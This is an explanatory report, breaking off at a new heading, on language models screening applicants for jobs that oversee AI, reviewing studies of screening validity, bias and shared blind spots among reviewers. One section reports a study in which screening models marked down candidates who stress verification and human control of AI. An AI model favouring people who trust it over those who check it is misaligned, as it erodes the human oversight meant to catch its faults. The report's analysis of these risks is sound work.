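# Using language models to screen and match candidates for safety-critical roles

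## How language models screen candidates, and which jobs oversee AI

Employers, fellowships and recruitment platforms now use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read applications, score applicants and suggest jobs that might suit them. A screener is a language model, or a tool built on one, that scores, ranks or filters applications before a human reads them or instead of a human reading them. In matching, the model recommends a suitable job, team or mentor for a candidate without passing or failing anyone.

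Critics of screening models report four problems. Many employers use similar models, so they may all reject the same people. Candidates learn to game the tools. Applicants, and often employers, find it hard to tell what a model rewards. Employers also judge the tools on data the tools have shaped, because they see job performance only for candidates who passed the screen.

These problems can arise in any occupation, but they matter more in oversight roles, where people check, test or correct AI systems or can stop them. A poor appointment can let a faulty system through, and a model that screens applicants helps choose the people who check models. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, already used model screening in 2026. Some people in the field want models to do the first reading of applications, some want to keep them out of oversight hiring altogether, and some would let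 them remove only the clearly weak applications.

### One application, step by step

Purdue University's summer research fellowship for undergraduates is an unusually well documented case. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how the program handled its 2026 applicants. A company hiring engineers would ask applicants for different things, but the early steps would be much the same.

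Student applications first go through an eligibility filter, which needs no language model. Purdue required a grade average of at least 3.2, a statement of purpose of at least 450 words, availability for the whole program and a few other criteria that a spreadsheet can check. These rules cut about 3,000 applications to about 1,200, so most unsuccessful applications never reached the model.

Many employers then use software to parse the résumé into fields for employers, dates, degrees and skills. If the parser misses a job, every later step proceeds as if the candidate never held it. Purdue's model scored only the statement of purpose.

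In the next step, rubric scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each statement from 0 to 3 on six criteria in three groups (passion, clarity of purpose and resilience). The prompt, meaning the written instructions to the model, described what earns each score. The model gave a reason for each score, with good and bad points and short excerpts from the statement as evidence. The team got better results from criteria based on observable behavior, such as whether the student had applied for opportunities through a competitive process, than from phrases like "contagious enthusiasm", which an older rubric for human graders had used. To calibrate the prompt, the program coordinator scored about three statements at each of three levels, and the team adjusted the wording until the model's scores matched the coordinator's. Agreement on the nine or so statements used to tune the prompt is weak evidence about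 the model's scores for the other 1,190, and Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they made no formal comparison with human graders.

The whole batch took 4.6 hours and cost $25, about two cents a statement. The team also ran two other OpenAI models and compared the total scores, which had a maximum of 18. For statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or above, the three models usually differed by about two points or less, but below 10 they differed by four or more on average. This is a problem for employers who want a model to reject people automatically, because the people rejected would be those with low scores. Some of the disagreement probably reflects the weaker models, because the team found GPT-5-mini inadequate for the task and the older GPT-4o too lenient or erratic with poor statements.

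Some tools rank applicants instead of scoring them. In pairwise ranking, the model compares two applications at a time and picks the stronger one. With 1,200 applicants there are 719,400 possible pairs, so a tool will normally compare only a sample and work out an order from the wins and losses, much as chess ratings do. The ranking doesn't show whether any of the applicants are good enough.

Candidates who pass the earlier stages may face an AI-led interview, in which a model asks questions by voice or text, follows up on the answers and scores the transcript. Some companies that recruit people to rate AI outputs work this way. Before or after the interview, the tool can also compare a candidate's profile with descriptions of teams or mentors and suggest a match. Somebody may well notice if a good candidate is sent to the wrong team, but a mistaken rejection ends the application.

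A person makes the final decision. At Purdue, the coordinator went through the applicants in order of total score, checked the quoted evidence and drew up the shortlist in about four hours, an average of 12 seconds for each of the 1,200 applicants. Aggarwal and colleagues call human review "non-negotiable", and it did precede every selection, but at that pace it mostly checks the model's scores and hardly reassesses the applications. Other organizations may automate more of the process. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, a review of the first year of AI screening at a program that selects social-impact ventures, reports close agreement between the model and human reviewers. MIT Solve planned to consider filtering out weaker applications automatically while guarding against wrongful rejections. Its reviewers judged 63% of the model's overall reasons for rejection clear and accurate enough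 to send to the applicants.

### Language models and older classifiers

Some of the evidence on automated hiring comes from an older technology, the trained classifier. An employer gives a statistical program past applicants' records and outcomes, and the program learns which features were associated with success. *Use Case 4*, a design for selection committees from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), combines a classifier with a language model. The classifier uses exam scores, publications and research experience to produce an "Interview Likelihood Score" from 0 to 100, based on past successful candidates. The language model summarizes the written material.

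Classifiers and prompted language models can go wrong for different reasons. A classifier's score roughly measures how closely a candidate resembles the people the employer chose before, so it repeats whatever was wrong with those choices. A prompted language model needs no hiring records from the employer. Its biases come from the developer's training and from the prompt, and employers that use the same model share any biases that come from its training. A finding about classifiers may also hold for language models, but it has to be tested on them first.

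### How to measure a screen

Validity is how well a selection score predicts job performance. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Recall is the share of suitable candidates whom the screen passes. Precision is the share of passed candidates who are suitable. Neither figure means much without the other, because a screen that passes everybody has perfect recall but is useless.

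Suppose 2,000 people apply and 60 of them are strong. The screen passes 600 applicants, including 54 of the strong ones, a recall of 90%.

| | Strong | Not strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 54 | 546 | 600 |
| Rejected | 6 | 1,394 | 1,400 |
| Total | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

Precision is 54 out of 600, or 9%. The screen still helps, because a human reader now finds one strong candidate in every 11 files instead of one in 33. Precision is low mostly because the base rate is low: only 3% of applicants were strong to begin with. If 600 of the 2,000 had been strong, a screen with the same error rates would have had a precision of about 58%.

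The six strong candidates in the rejected pile are harder to deal with because they never do the job, so no record shows that they would have done it well. A spot check could easily miss them too. Someone who rereads 100 of the 1,400 rejected files at random has about a 64% chance of finding none of the six, and would need to reread roughly 450 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes how well a score separates strong candidates from weak ones, without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen strong candidate scores above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the screen in the example has an AUC of about 0.9, which is good. A screen with an AUC of 0.7 that also passed 600 people would keep about 35 of the strong candidates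 and lose about 25.

Range restriction makes it harder to check a screen's validity after hiring. Employers see performance only among the people they hired, who mostly had high scores, and within a narrow band of scores the link to performance looks weaker than it is. If a score correlates with performance at 0.5 across all applicants and the employer hires only the top 30% by score, the correlation among those hired is about 0.28 (again assuming bell curves). A low correlation among employees is therefore weak evidence that a screen failed.

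### How many employers use them

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely depending on who conducts the survey. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its own research panel between December 5 and 23, 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Among respondents' organizations, 39% used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR. The figures are unweighted, SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, and "AI" covers far more than language models. Routine uses included résumé parsing, and more advanced ones included matching candidates to jobs. Fifty-six percent of respondents said they do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed.

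Surveys by vendors, companies that sell to employers or job seekers, give much higher figures. Workplace Journal's *AI now plays decisive role in hiring process, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, which sells résumé-writing tools. The survey found that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, and 65% of the managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before review. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a survey by Resume Genius, another seller of résumé tools, which put general use at nearly 80%. But only 19% of Resume Genius's respondents said that AI screens out some candidates under rules set by humans, and 6% said that it can advance or reject people with limited human review.

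The 65% and 6% figures seem unlikely to describe the same practice. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap, since a manager could count a simple eligibility rule as automatic rejection. Both companies also gain when job seekers believe that a machine reads their résumé first. A third vendor, the recruiting-software company Avature, found that 64% of its respondents were comfortable letting AI match candidates to roles, while 8% trusted it to make hiring decisions without human oversight. The SHRM figures are the safer guide, and they show that AI in recruiting is common at large employers but still a minority practice overall.

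### The jobs that oversee AI

Safety researchers design and test methods for keeping AI systems under control, for instance by running an experiment to see whether a new training method reduces harmful outputs. According to MATS Research, which runs the fellowship and interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, the leading AI companies separate this job from that of putting the methods into products. Engineers on the product side have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. A poor hire in research can produce a flawed safeguard that looks sound. The more immediate problem is that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors, and a weak hire takes one of those places.

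An evaluator measures what a model can do and how it behaves before and after release. Much of the work is now reading long transcripts of what an AI agent did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. An evaluator who misreads the transcript may clear a dangerous model, and few others could catch the error. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies choose.

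Red-teamers attack a system to find ways around its safeguards before somebody hostile does. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, reports that it red-teamed Anthropic's "auto-mode" and plans more red-teaming campaigns with several labs. It says the main obstacle to its monitoring work is a lack of people. When a red-teamer misses an attack, the developer releases the system with that weakness, believing it was tested carefully.

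Human raters compare two answers from a model and mark the better one, and developers train the model on many of these judgments. One careless rater does little harm, but a preference that many raters share, such as favoring confident answers over correct ones, doesn't average out, and training passes it on to the model. A screening process that keeps selecting the same kind of rater could create such a shared preference.

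The remaining role often goes to an existing employee. An organization that uses a high-risk AI system, say for lending or medical decisions, assigns someone to oversee it, as EU law requires. The overseer checks the system's recommendation against the case and overrides it when it is wrong. An overseer who is passive or intimidated by the system signs off on bad decisions. Sometimes there is nobody to appoint. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called human oversight "untenable" at an event in October 2026 because the government lacks the staff. Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor the networks continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection defended human oversight at the same event.

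### Few posts, many applicants

There are many raters, and overseers work across ordinary organizations, but there are few specialist jobs. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from a combined 400 in 2022. Britain's AISI lists more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and reports that people have left and that it has no permanent leader.

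Openings are correspondingly scarce. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* lists 12 of the openings at Apollo Research, six at AISI and three at METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents. Not all of these are oversight roles, and the count excludes jobs that organizations fill through their networks without advertising.

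AI safety has many applicants but too few senior people. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in the field in 2026, even though many of the programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. More than ten hiring managers told BlueDot Impact, a training organization, that small organizations want staff who can lead work independently from the start (*We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*). MATS Research heard the same and concluded that organizations short of supervisors "cannot afford hiring mistakes". These organizations rely most on having worked with a candidate or on the recommendation of a colleague they trust, and a model that reads only a résumé and a statement has neither kind of evidence.

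*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports, based on interviews, that one organization received 670 applications for a single post. Some employers it describes would rather leave a post empty than risk the wrong hire, and posts stay open for months. Yet one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. For an employer like that with a single post to fill, losing six strong candidates out of 60 may do almost no harm. Losing strong candidates matters much more when the post needs a senior researcher and only two or three have applied, or when every employer's screen rejects the same six.

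Credentials on paper also mislead human readers in this field. One organization in the same interviews found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Reported reading times range from 30 seconds per résumé to about five minutes per candidate, or roughly 6 to 56 hours for 670 applications. Zurek reports that, anecdotally, language models don't do this reading very well. Staff at the fellowships are mostly skeptical too, though some would let a model reject the most obvious mismatches.

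## The case for model screening and how well its scores track ability

The recruitment platform micro1 drew 34,493 applicants for one junior web developer job, according to *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025). A single recruiter spending five minutes on each application would need almost 2,900 hours to read them all. In the routine that the paper uses as a benchmark, recruiters look at 200 applications at a time and stop once the interview slots are full, so most applications go unread. The first argument for model screening is that a mediocre reading of every application may be better than a careful reading of the first few hundred.

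Human grading is also slow and inconsistent. In earlier years Purdue had to recruit and train a team of graders, divide up the statements and reconcile the scores, which took weeks. Aggarwal and colleagues cite research showing that human grades vary with the time of day, the grader's fatigue and other factors unrelated to the applicant. They argue that a model with a human check should be judged against the human-only process it replaces. A model applies the same written rubric to every statement, and an employer who dislikes the results can change the prompt and rescore everyone overnight, which a team of graders cannot do.

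Defenders can also argue that model screening helps applicants without connections. A newcomer from an unknown university may have nobody in the field to recommend them, but at Purdue's cost of two cents a statement, a model can at least read their application. Some evidence suggests that AI assessment helps people with thin credentials. When Aka and colleagues ranked micro1's candidates by résumé score and again by their score in an AI-led interview, the third who gained most from the switch had an average of 2.7 years of experience, against 5.6 for the third who gained least. Those who gained most also had much lower résumé scores and fewer master's degrees. Thin credentials aren't the same as a lack of connections, though the two probably often go together.

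### How well people screen

Research on human screening gives the defenders some support. According to Aka and colleagues' summary of the literature, personnel researchers have long found that structured assessments predict job performance better than résumés or unstructured interviews. In a structured assessment, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the assessor scores the answers against a fixed standard. Because this is expensive, employers usually save it for the last few candidates and rely on the weaker evidence for the first cut, which removes most people.

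Two older studies in the same summary compare people with algorithms. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who overrode the score from a job test hired people who left sooner than those the test would have picked. Cowgill (2020) found that a machine-learning résumé screener chose better candidates than human reviewers and raised interview rates for people with unusual backgrounds. Neither study used a language model, and length of service is a rough measure of performance, since good people leave too. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that human judgment is the safe default.

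In a more recent field experiment with more than 3,000 job applicants, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a current AI system assess the same interviews. The recruiters' assessments showed cognitive biases that the AI's did not. But requiring a recorded, AI-assessed interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. An employer looking for two or three exceptional people may lose more from these withdrawals than it gains from assessing the remaining applicants more consistently.

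### Experiments with AI interviewers

In the largest field experiment, an AI system conducted interviews and people judged them. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran the experiment at PSG Global Solutions, a recruiting firm owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance. PSG hires entry-level customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Applicants who had passed an initial screen were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The sample covered 70,884 applications for 48 job postings. Recruiters and the voice agent used the same interview guide and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test before deciding whether to make an offer.

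Applicants interviewed by the AI received offers 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those interviewed by a human. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of PSG's own recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would be worse.

Leniency among recruiters doesn't seem to explain the increase in offers. Recruiters did give higher interview scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, mostly by moving people from low scores to medium ones. But leniency should have brought in weaker hires who left sooner. Instead, among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there after a month. In the revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026)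 also report no decline in hires' productivity. They attribute the gains to consistency. When many recruiters conduct the same interview differently, they add noise to what the employer learns about candidates, and the voice agent removes some of it.

Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected another 7%. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, so the firm saved less time than it might seem.

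The experiment's main limit for this report is that the voice agent never scored or rejected anybody. The experiment is good evidence for asking everyone the same questions but provides little evidence about letting a model judge the answers. PSG supplied the data and, according to Jabarian and Henkel, had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG and renewed a research partnership with the firm for five years.

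At micro1, the model does judge the answers. Its AI interviewer talks to a candidate for 30 to 40 minutes, sets a short coding task for technical jobs and rates each required skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". A recruiter sees the ratings and draws up a shortlist. A hiring manager then interviews each candidate on it, without knowing how they were shortlisted, and passes or fails them.

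Aka and colleagues ran two experiments with this system. In one, which held the pool of candidates fixed, all 1,108 had completed the AI interview, but only half went to recruiters who could see the results. Of the finalists those recruiters chose, 46% passed the hiring manager's interview, compared with 29% of the finalists chosen from résumés. The gap of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

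The other experiment used the 34,493 applicants for the web-developer job. About 70% were invited to the AI interview, and the rest went through ordinary screening. Each route sent 35 finalists to the hiring manager, who passed 19 from the AI route and 12 from the ordinary one. This gap is suggestive at best, because chance would produce one at least that large about 15% of the time if the two routes were equally good. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) originally relied on this experiment alone and presented the gap as a demonstration that AI-assisted recruitment finds better candidates. The revised version adds the fixed-pool experiment and acknowledges that the true effects may be much smaller.

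The ordinary route was also a weak baseline. Its recruiters worked with a keyword-based résumé score, which could do little to help them pick 35 candidates because 1,400 had the maximum score. The AI interview beat a keyword filter followed by a hurried human review, but nobody tested it against a careful reading of the résumés.

The study's most convincing finding is that the AI interview revealed false claims on résumés. About 21% of the candidates who completed the interview in the web-developer experiment had listed at least one required skill in which the model found no proficiency. An independent developer who hadn't seen the model's ratings checked 60 of the interviews and agreed with 96% of the skill ratings. In every disagreement, the developer rated the candidate lower than the model had.

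The AI's skill ratings helped most with junior candidates. In micro1's historical records, a statistical model that used résumés and basic details predicted who would pass the final interview with an AUC of 0.62 for junior jobs, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding the skill ratings raised the AUC to 0.79. For other jobs, the AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.86. These figures cover only candidates whom recruiters had already advanced. They measure how well the model predicted a hiring manager's decision, because micro1's data don't include job performance.

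Applicants spent about 53 hours for every hour that recruiters saved, and three-quarters of those invited never completed the AI interview. The study was not fully independent, since micro1 built the system and supplied the data, and two of the four authors work there. The prompts and scoring method are proprietary.

### Agreement with human readers

Organizations that deploy a screener usually check whether it agrees with their staff. Purdue checked this only informally, and Aggarwal and colleagues cannot isolate the tool's contribution because final selection also used criteria beyond the statement of purpose. Purdue's three OpenAI models agreed on strong statements, which makes the scores look stable, but models from one developer can easily make the same mistake.

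MIT Solve went further with a tool, developed with Harvard Business School and the University of Washington's Foster School of Business, that estimated each venture's chance of passing and sorted the applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Staff then audited 80 of the tool's pass and fail decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed, which adds some reading later but harms no applicant. In the other two, the tool had failed an application that staff had passed. On a second look, staff agreed with one of these rejections and judged the other wrong, though that application would not have reached the semifinals.

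This result is encouraging for anyone who wants models to remove only the weak applications. But MIT Solve didn't say how many of the 80 were rejections, and one wrongful rejection among five would be a much worse record than one among 40. The outcome for the "To Review" group is also somewhat reassuring. Staff rejected between 59% and 73% of these applications, depending on the category, and only 3% reached the semifinals, so the tool had left many weak applications for staff to judge rather than rejecting them outright. Among the applications it passed, those with a higher estimated chance also tended to get better scores from human reviewers in the next round.

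The tool's reasons were much less reliable. When staff and the tool both rejected an application, staff found at least one of the tool's listed reasons wrong 53% of the time. The tool may therefore have rejected some applications correctly but for the wrong reasons.

Agreement with staff is also a weaker test than it seems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on AI in recruitment, cautions against treating human judgments as the truth. Suppose staff ratings correlate with job performance at 0.2 and a model's scores correlate with those ratings at 0.9, which would look like excellent agreement. The model's correlation with performance could then lie between about −0.25 and 0.61. The model could predict performance much better than staff do, or it could tend to give weaker performers higher scores, and further checks against the same staff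 ratings would not settle which.

### Tests with a known right answer

Another approach is to give the model pairs of candidates whose correct order is beyond dispute. Real applicants rarely provide such pairs, because one may have a better degree and the other a more relevant job. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) construct them in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They take a real job advertisement, list its required and preferred qualifications, and have a language model write a résumé with exactly the required ones. They then remove one, two or three of these to make a weaker candidate, or add preferred qualifications to make a stronger one, so the better résumé in each pair has all the other's qualifications and at least one more.

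The screening model must then pick the better résumé or decline to choose, and declining counts as a failure when one résumé really is better. Castleman and colleagues call the share of correct choices "criterion validity". It measures whether a model reads résumés correctly, which is necessary but far from sufficient for predicting job performance. The table gives the results for five of the nine models they tested. The results are ranges because Claude wrote one set of résumés and Gemini another.

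| Screening model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The better models hardly ever missed a gap of three qualifications but missed a gap of one more often. In most failures, the model declined to choose. This was true of about nine in ten of GPT-5's failures, which suggests that it chose the weaker candidate in only 1% or 2% of the closest pairs. An employer can tolerate this if a human reviews the undecided cases. But a tool that must rank every applicant has to guess in those cases, and in a competitive field many applicants will be one qualification apart.

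Castleman and colleagues also tested the models on real résumés, which they took from a Reddit forum and altered in the same way. Scores fell by nine points on average, and GPT-5's went from 94% to 87%. The models were slightly worse at spotting differences in soft skills such as curiosity (81%) than in educational credentials (85%). When two equally qualified candidates differed only in signs of race or gender, most of the models picked one in more than 10% of cases rather than treating them as tied, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. When they had to choose, the models picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

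All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger, newer ones did best, so current models would probably score higher. I expect the gap on soft skills to close last, but nobody has measured this.

A screener should also give the same answer when the same facts are presented differently. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. Each candidate's résumé came in five forms: an original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose and one with the jumbled layout that document conversion can produce. An automatic check removed any version that changed the facts. Each model scored the résumés one at a time, and the researchers then compared the scores within each pair of candidates.

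The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, put the stronger candidate ahead 78% of the time, but changing the presentation altered 29.6% of its pairwise decisions. For the other models, the figure ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. These numbers somewhat overstate the harm. Each occupation has two strong, two borderline and two weak candidates, so a fifth of the possible pairs are between equals, where a change of order matters less. Some changes also corrected an earlier mistake. More importantly, Chen and Xiao tested only small open models, with about two to eight billion parameters, and an employer using a leading model should not expect rates this high. Employers can easily check their own tool by reformatting a few hundred applications and seeing how many decisions change.

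Newer and larger models have their own weaknesses. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 210 constructed résumés for 14 jobs in India. They varied both the résumé and the form of the question, asking for a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a comparison of two candidates or a ranking of four.

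Scores out of 100 responded best to changes in qualifications, and yes-or-no decisions responded worst. For a backend engineering job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time when asked for a yes or no. A model can therefore rank candidates correctly and still use the wrong cut-off for shortlisting them. MiniMax-M3 usually shortlisted a candidate it had scored 60, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually rejected a candidate it had given the same score, so an employer who changes models has to set the cut-off again.

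The checklist results weaken the claim that a model applies the same rubric to everyone, because a model can use the same checklist for every candidate and still miss the absence of a required qualification. All four models reliably detected when a résumé gained a preferred qualification, but they were much less reliable at detecting when a required one was removed. Detection rates for missing requirements ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

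In side-by-side comparisons, all four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second in the prompt, and two, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. Castleman and colleagues put their pairs in random order, so their averages would not show an effect like this. A tool that ranks applicants by comparing pairs can run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of model calls, and treat a changed answer as a tie.

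None of these tests gave human screeners the same task, so the defenders' main question remains open. The closest human benchmark comes from Roy and colleagues, who had fifteen experts in the relevant fields review the résumé pairs to check the materials. The experts agreed with the intended order 81% of the time on average, so either some of the "known" answers were debatable or the experts made mistakes too. On this evidence, a good model may well read a résumé about as accurately as a specialist, and more accurately than a recruiter who spends 30 seconds on it.

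### Job performance and oversight roles

A model can read résumés accurately without predicting who will do the job well. Roy and colleagues state that their audit does not establish predictive validity. No test with constructed résumés can, because the candidates don't exist and have no job performance to measure. The micro1 experiments end with the hiring manager's verdict, and MIT Solve's comparison ends with later reviewers' scores. Only the PSG experiment follows people into the job, and it follows only those whom a human recruiter had chosen to hire.

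The jobs in these studies are also mostly unlike oversight roles. Among oversight roles, human raters are the closest match to PSG's customer-service staff, since companies recruit them in large numbers for structured work. Chicago Booth reports Jabarian as saying that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. But staying in the job for a month doesn't show that a rater can tell a correct answer from a confident but wrong one.

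The micro1 results are more useful for junior technical posts in AI safety. The fixed-pool experiment included a machine-learning engineering job, and safety teams, like other employers, would benefit from an interview that identifies candidates who lack the skills they list on their résumés. But few of the field's openings are for juniors, and Aka and colleagues expect smaller gains for senior, leadership and specialist roles.

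Purdue's applicants, students writing about why they want to do research, look most like applicants to a safety research fellowship. Purdue has no results on how the selected students did. The MATS fellowship has published validity figures for its own model screening, and these are a better guide for such applicants than any results from customer service or web development.

These studies are even less applicable to evaluators and red-teamers, whose work depends on noticing what is wrong in a long transcript or finding an attack that the developer didn't think of. None of the studies measured either ability. An employer could test for both with a work sample, such as a transcript with a planted fault, and then check whether the model's scores on the written applications predict who finds it.

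## The case against model screening for oversight jobs

A screening model could predict each candidate's performance well and still select a weak team. Organizations that check AI systems usually rely on several people, hoping that one will notice what the others overlook. If the same model chose all of them, they may overlook the same things.

The argument has four steps. First, oversight works because several people fail in different ways. Second, a single screener that picks them all can give them a shared blind spot. Third, the AI system they check may have the same blind spot. Fourth, nobody learns of the problem until the team misses something important. Only the second step has much published research behind it, and the third and fourth are mostly inference.

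### Five reviewers and a shared blind spot

Suppose five people review an AI system before release, and each has a 20% chance of missing a given flaw. If their misses are independent, so that one person's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

Now suppose that 10% of flaws fall in a blind spot that all five reviewers share. If each reviewer misses all of those flaws and one in nine of the rest, each still misses 20% overall (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.20). An employer who tested them one by one would see the same miss rate as before. But the chance that all five miss a flaw is now 0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)⁵, or about 10%, over 300 times higher than if they missed flaws independently.

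| Team | Flaws that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% |
| Two independent reviewers | 4% |
| Five independent reviewers | 0.03% |
| Five who share the blind spot | 10% |
| Four who share it and one who doesn't | 2% |

Adding reviewers who share the same blind spot hardly helps. Fifty of them would still miss 10% of flaws, more than two independent reviewers would miss. Even if the blind spot covered only 1% of flaws, the team of five would miss about 1%, roughly 30 times as many as five independent reviewers would.

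No real team is fully independent, because people who read the same papers and use the same tools will share some errors however they were hired. The important question is how much a screener adds to these shared errors, and we can't estimate that from the example because its numbers are invented.

A screener could greatly increase the risk that a whole team shares a blind spot, even without rejecting every candidate of one type. Suppose half of the qualified applicants habitually verify a certain kind of claim and the other half take it on trust. If an employer picks five at random, the chance that none of them verifies it is about 3%. If screening makes each hire 80% likely to be someone who takes the claim on trust, that chance rises to 33%, and at 90% it is 59%.

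### From the screener to the team

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models screening résumés tended to mark down candidates who stress verification and human control of AI. They then simulated company boards whose members all held the same attitude to AI, and had each board vote on 154 proposals. Some proposals were sound, while others were persuasive but contained one fatal flaw that a reader could find in the text, such as sums that didn't add up or a breach of regulations.

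Boards of AI-trusting members approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, while boards of AI-skeptical members approved 14.9%. Boards that used AI pragmatically, without expressing trust or distrust, approved 77%, and boards whose members never mentioned AI approved 51.4%. Every kind of board approved at least 97.5% of the sound proposals, so the skeptics' caution blocked very few of them.

GPT-4o played every member of these boards, and a model instructed to stress verification will verify more, so the instructions partly determined the result. Members of a board also shared the same instructions and the same AI-written analysis of each proposal, which probably made them more alike than any five employees would be. The results also don't show whether a board approved a flawed proposal because each member was lax or because careful members all overlooked the same thing, and only the second is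 a failure of independence. The simulation makes the step plausible but doesn't indicate how large the effect would be among people.

Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, has focused more on the people rejected than on those selected. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that one vendor's algorithms rejected some applicants for every position they applied for, more often than chance would explain. Those algorithms scored online games and weren't language models. Criteria that keep excluding the same people presumably also keep admitting similar ones, but two people with similar game scores wouldn't necessarily miss the same flaw in a transcript.

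### Overlap with the system under review

The model that screens applicants for an oversight job may be the same model they would later review, or one from the same developer with similar training. If the model favors fluent, confident explanations, it may score applications written that way highly and also explain its own mistakes that way. Reviewers hired partly because they share that preference would find it hard to doubt such explanations.

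This is inference, and it could fail at several points. The way people write applications may have little to do with how they read transcripts, and a reviewer who writes confidently may be quick to distrust confidence in others. A simulation by Mao and colleagues provides a little indirect support. Trusting boards approved flawed proposals to hand decisions over to AI agents 27.8 percentage points more often than flawed proposals about ordinary operations. For pragmatic boards the gap was 36.4 points, while skeptical boards were slightly stricter about the AI proposals. However, being willing to delegate to AI isn't the same as sharing a particular model's blind spots.

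An employer could test whether the reviewers and the model miss the same faults by planting faults in transcripts, giving the transcripts to both, and comparing the results. If the reviewers did no better on the faults the model missed than they did overall, they would add little where the organization most needs them.

Without such a test, the problem is hard to see, because an organization can count only the flaws that somebody finds. In the example of the five reviewers with a shared blind spot, each would seem to miss only 11% of known flaws. A manager who assumed their errors were independent would calculate that about one flaw in 59,000 gets past all five, when one in ten actually does. The reviewers would also agree with one another more than independent reviewers do, and a manager could easily mistake that agreement for reliability. Planted faults expose the blind spot only if the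 person planting them can think of the right kind, which is less likely if the same screener selected that person.

### Who oversees the hiring model

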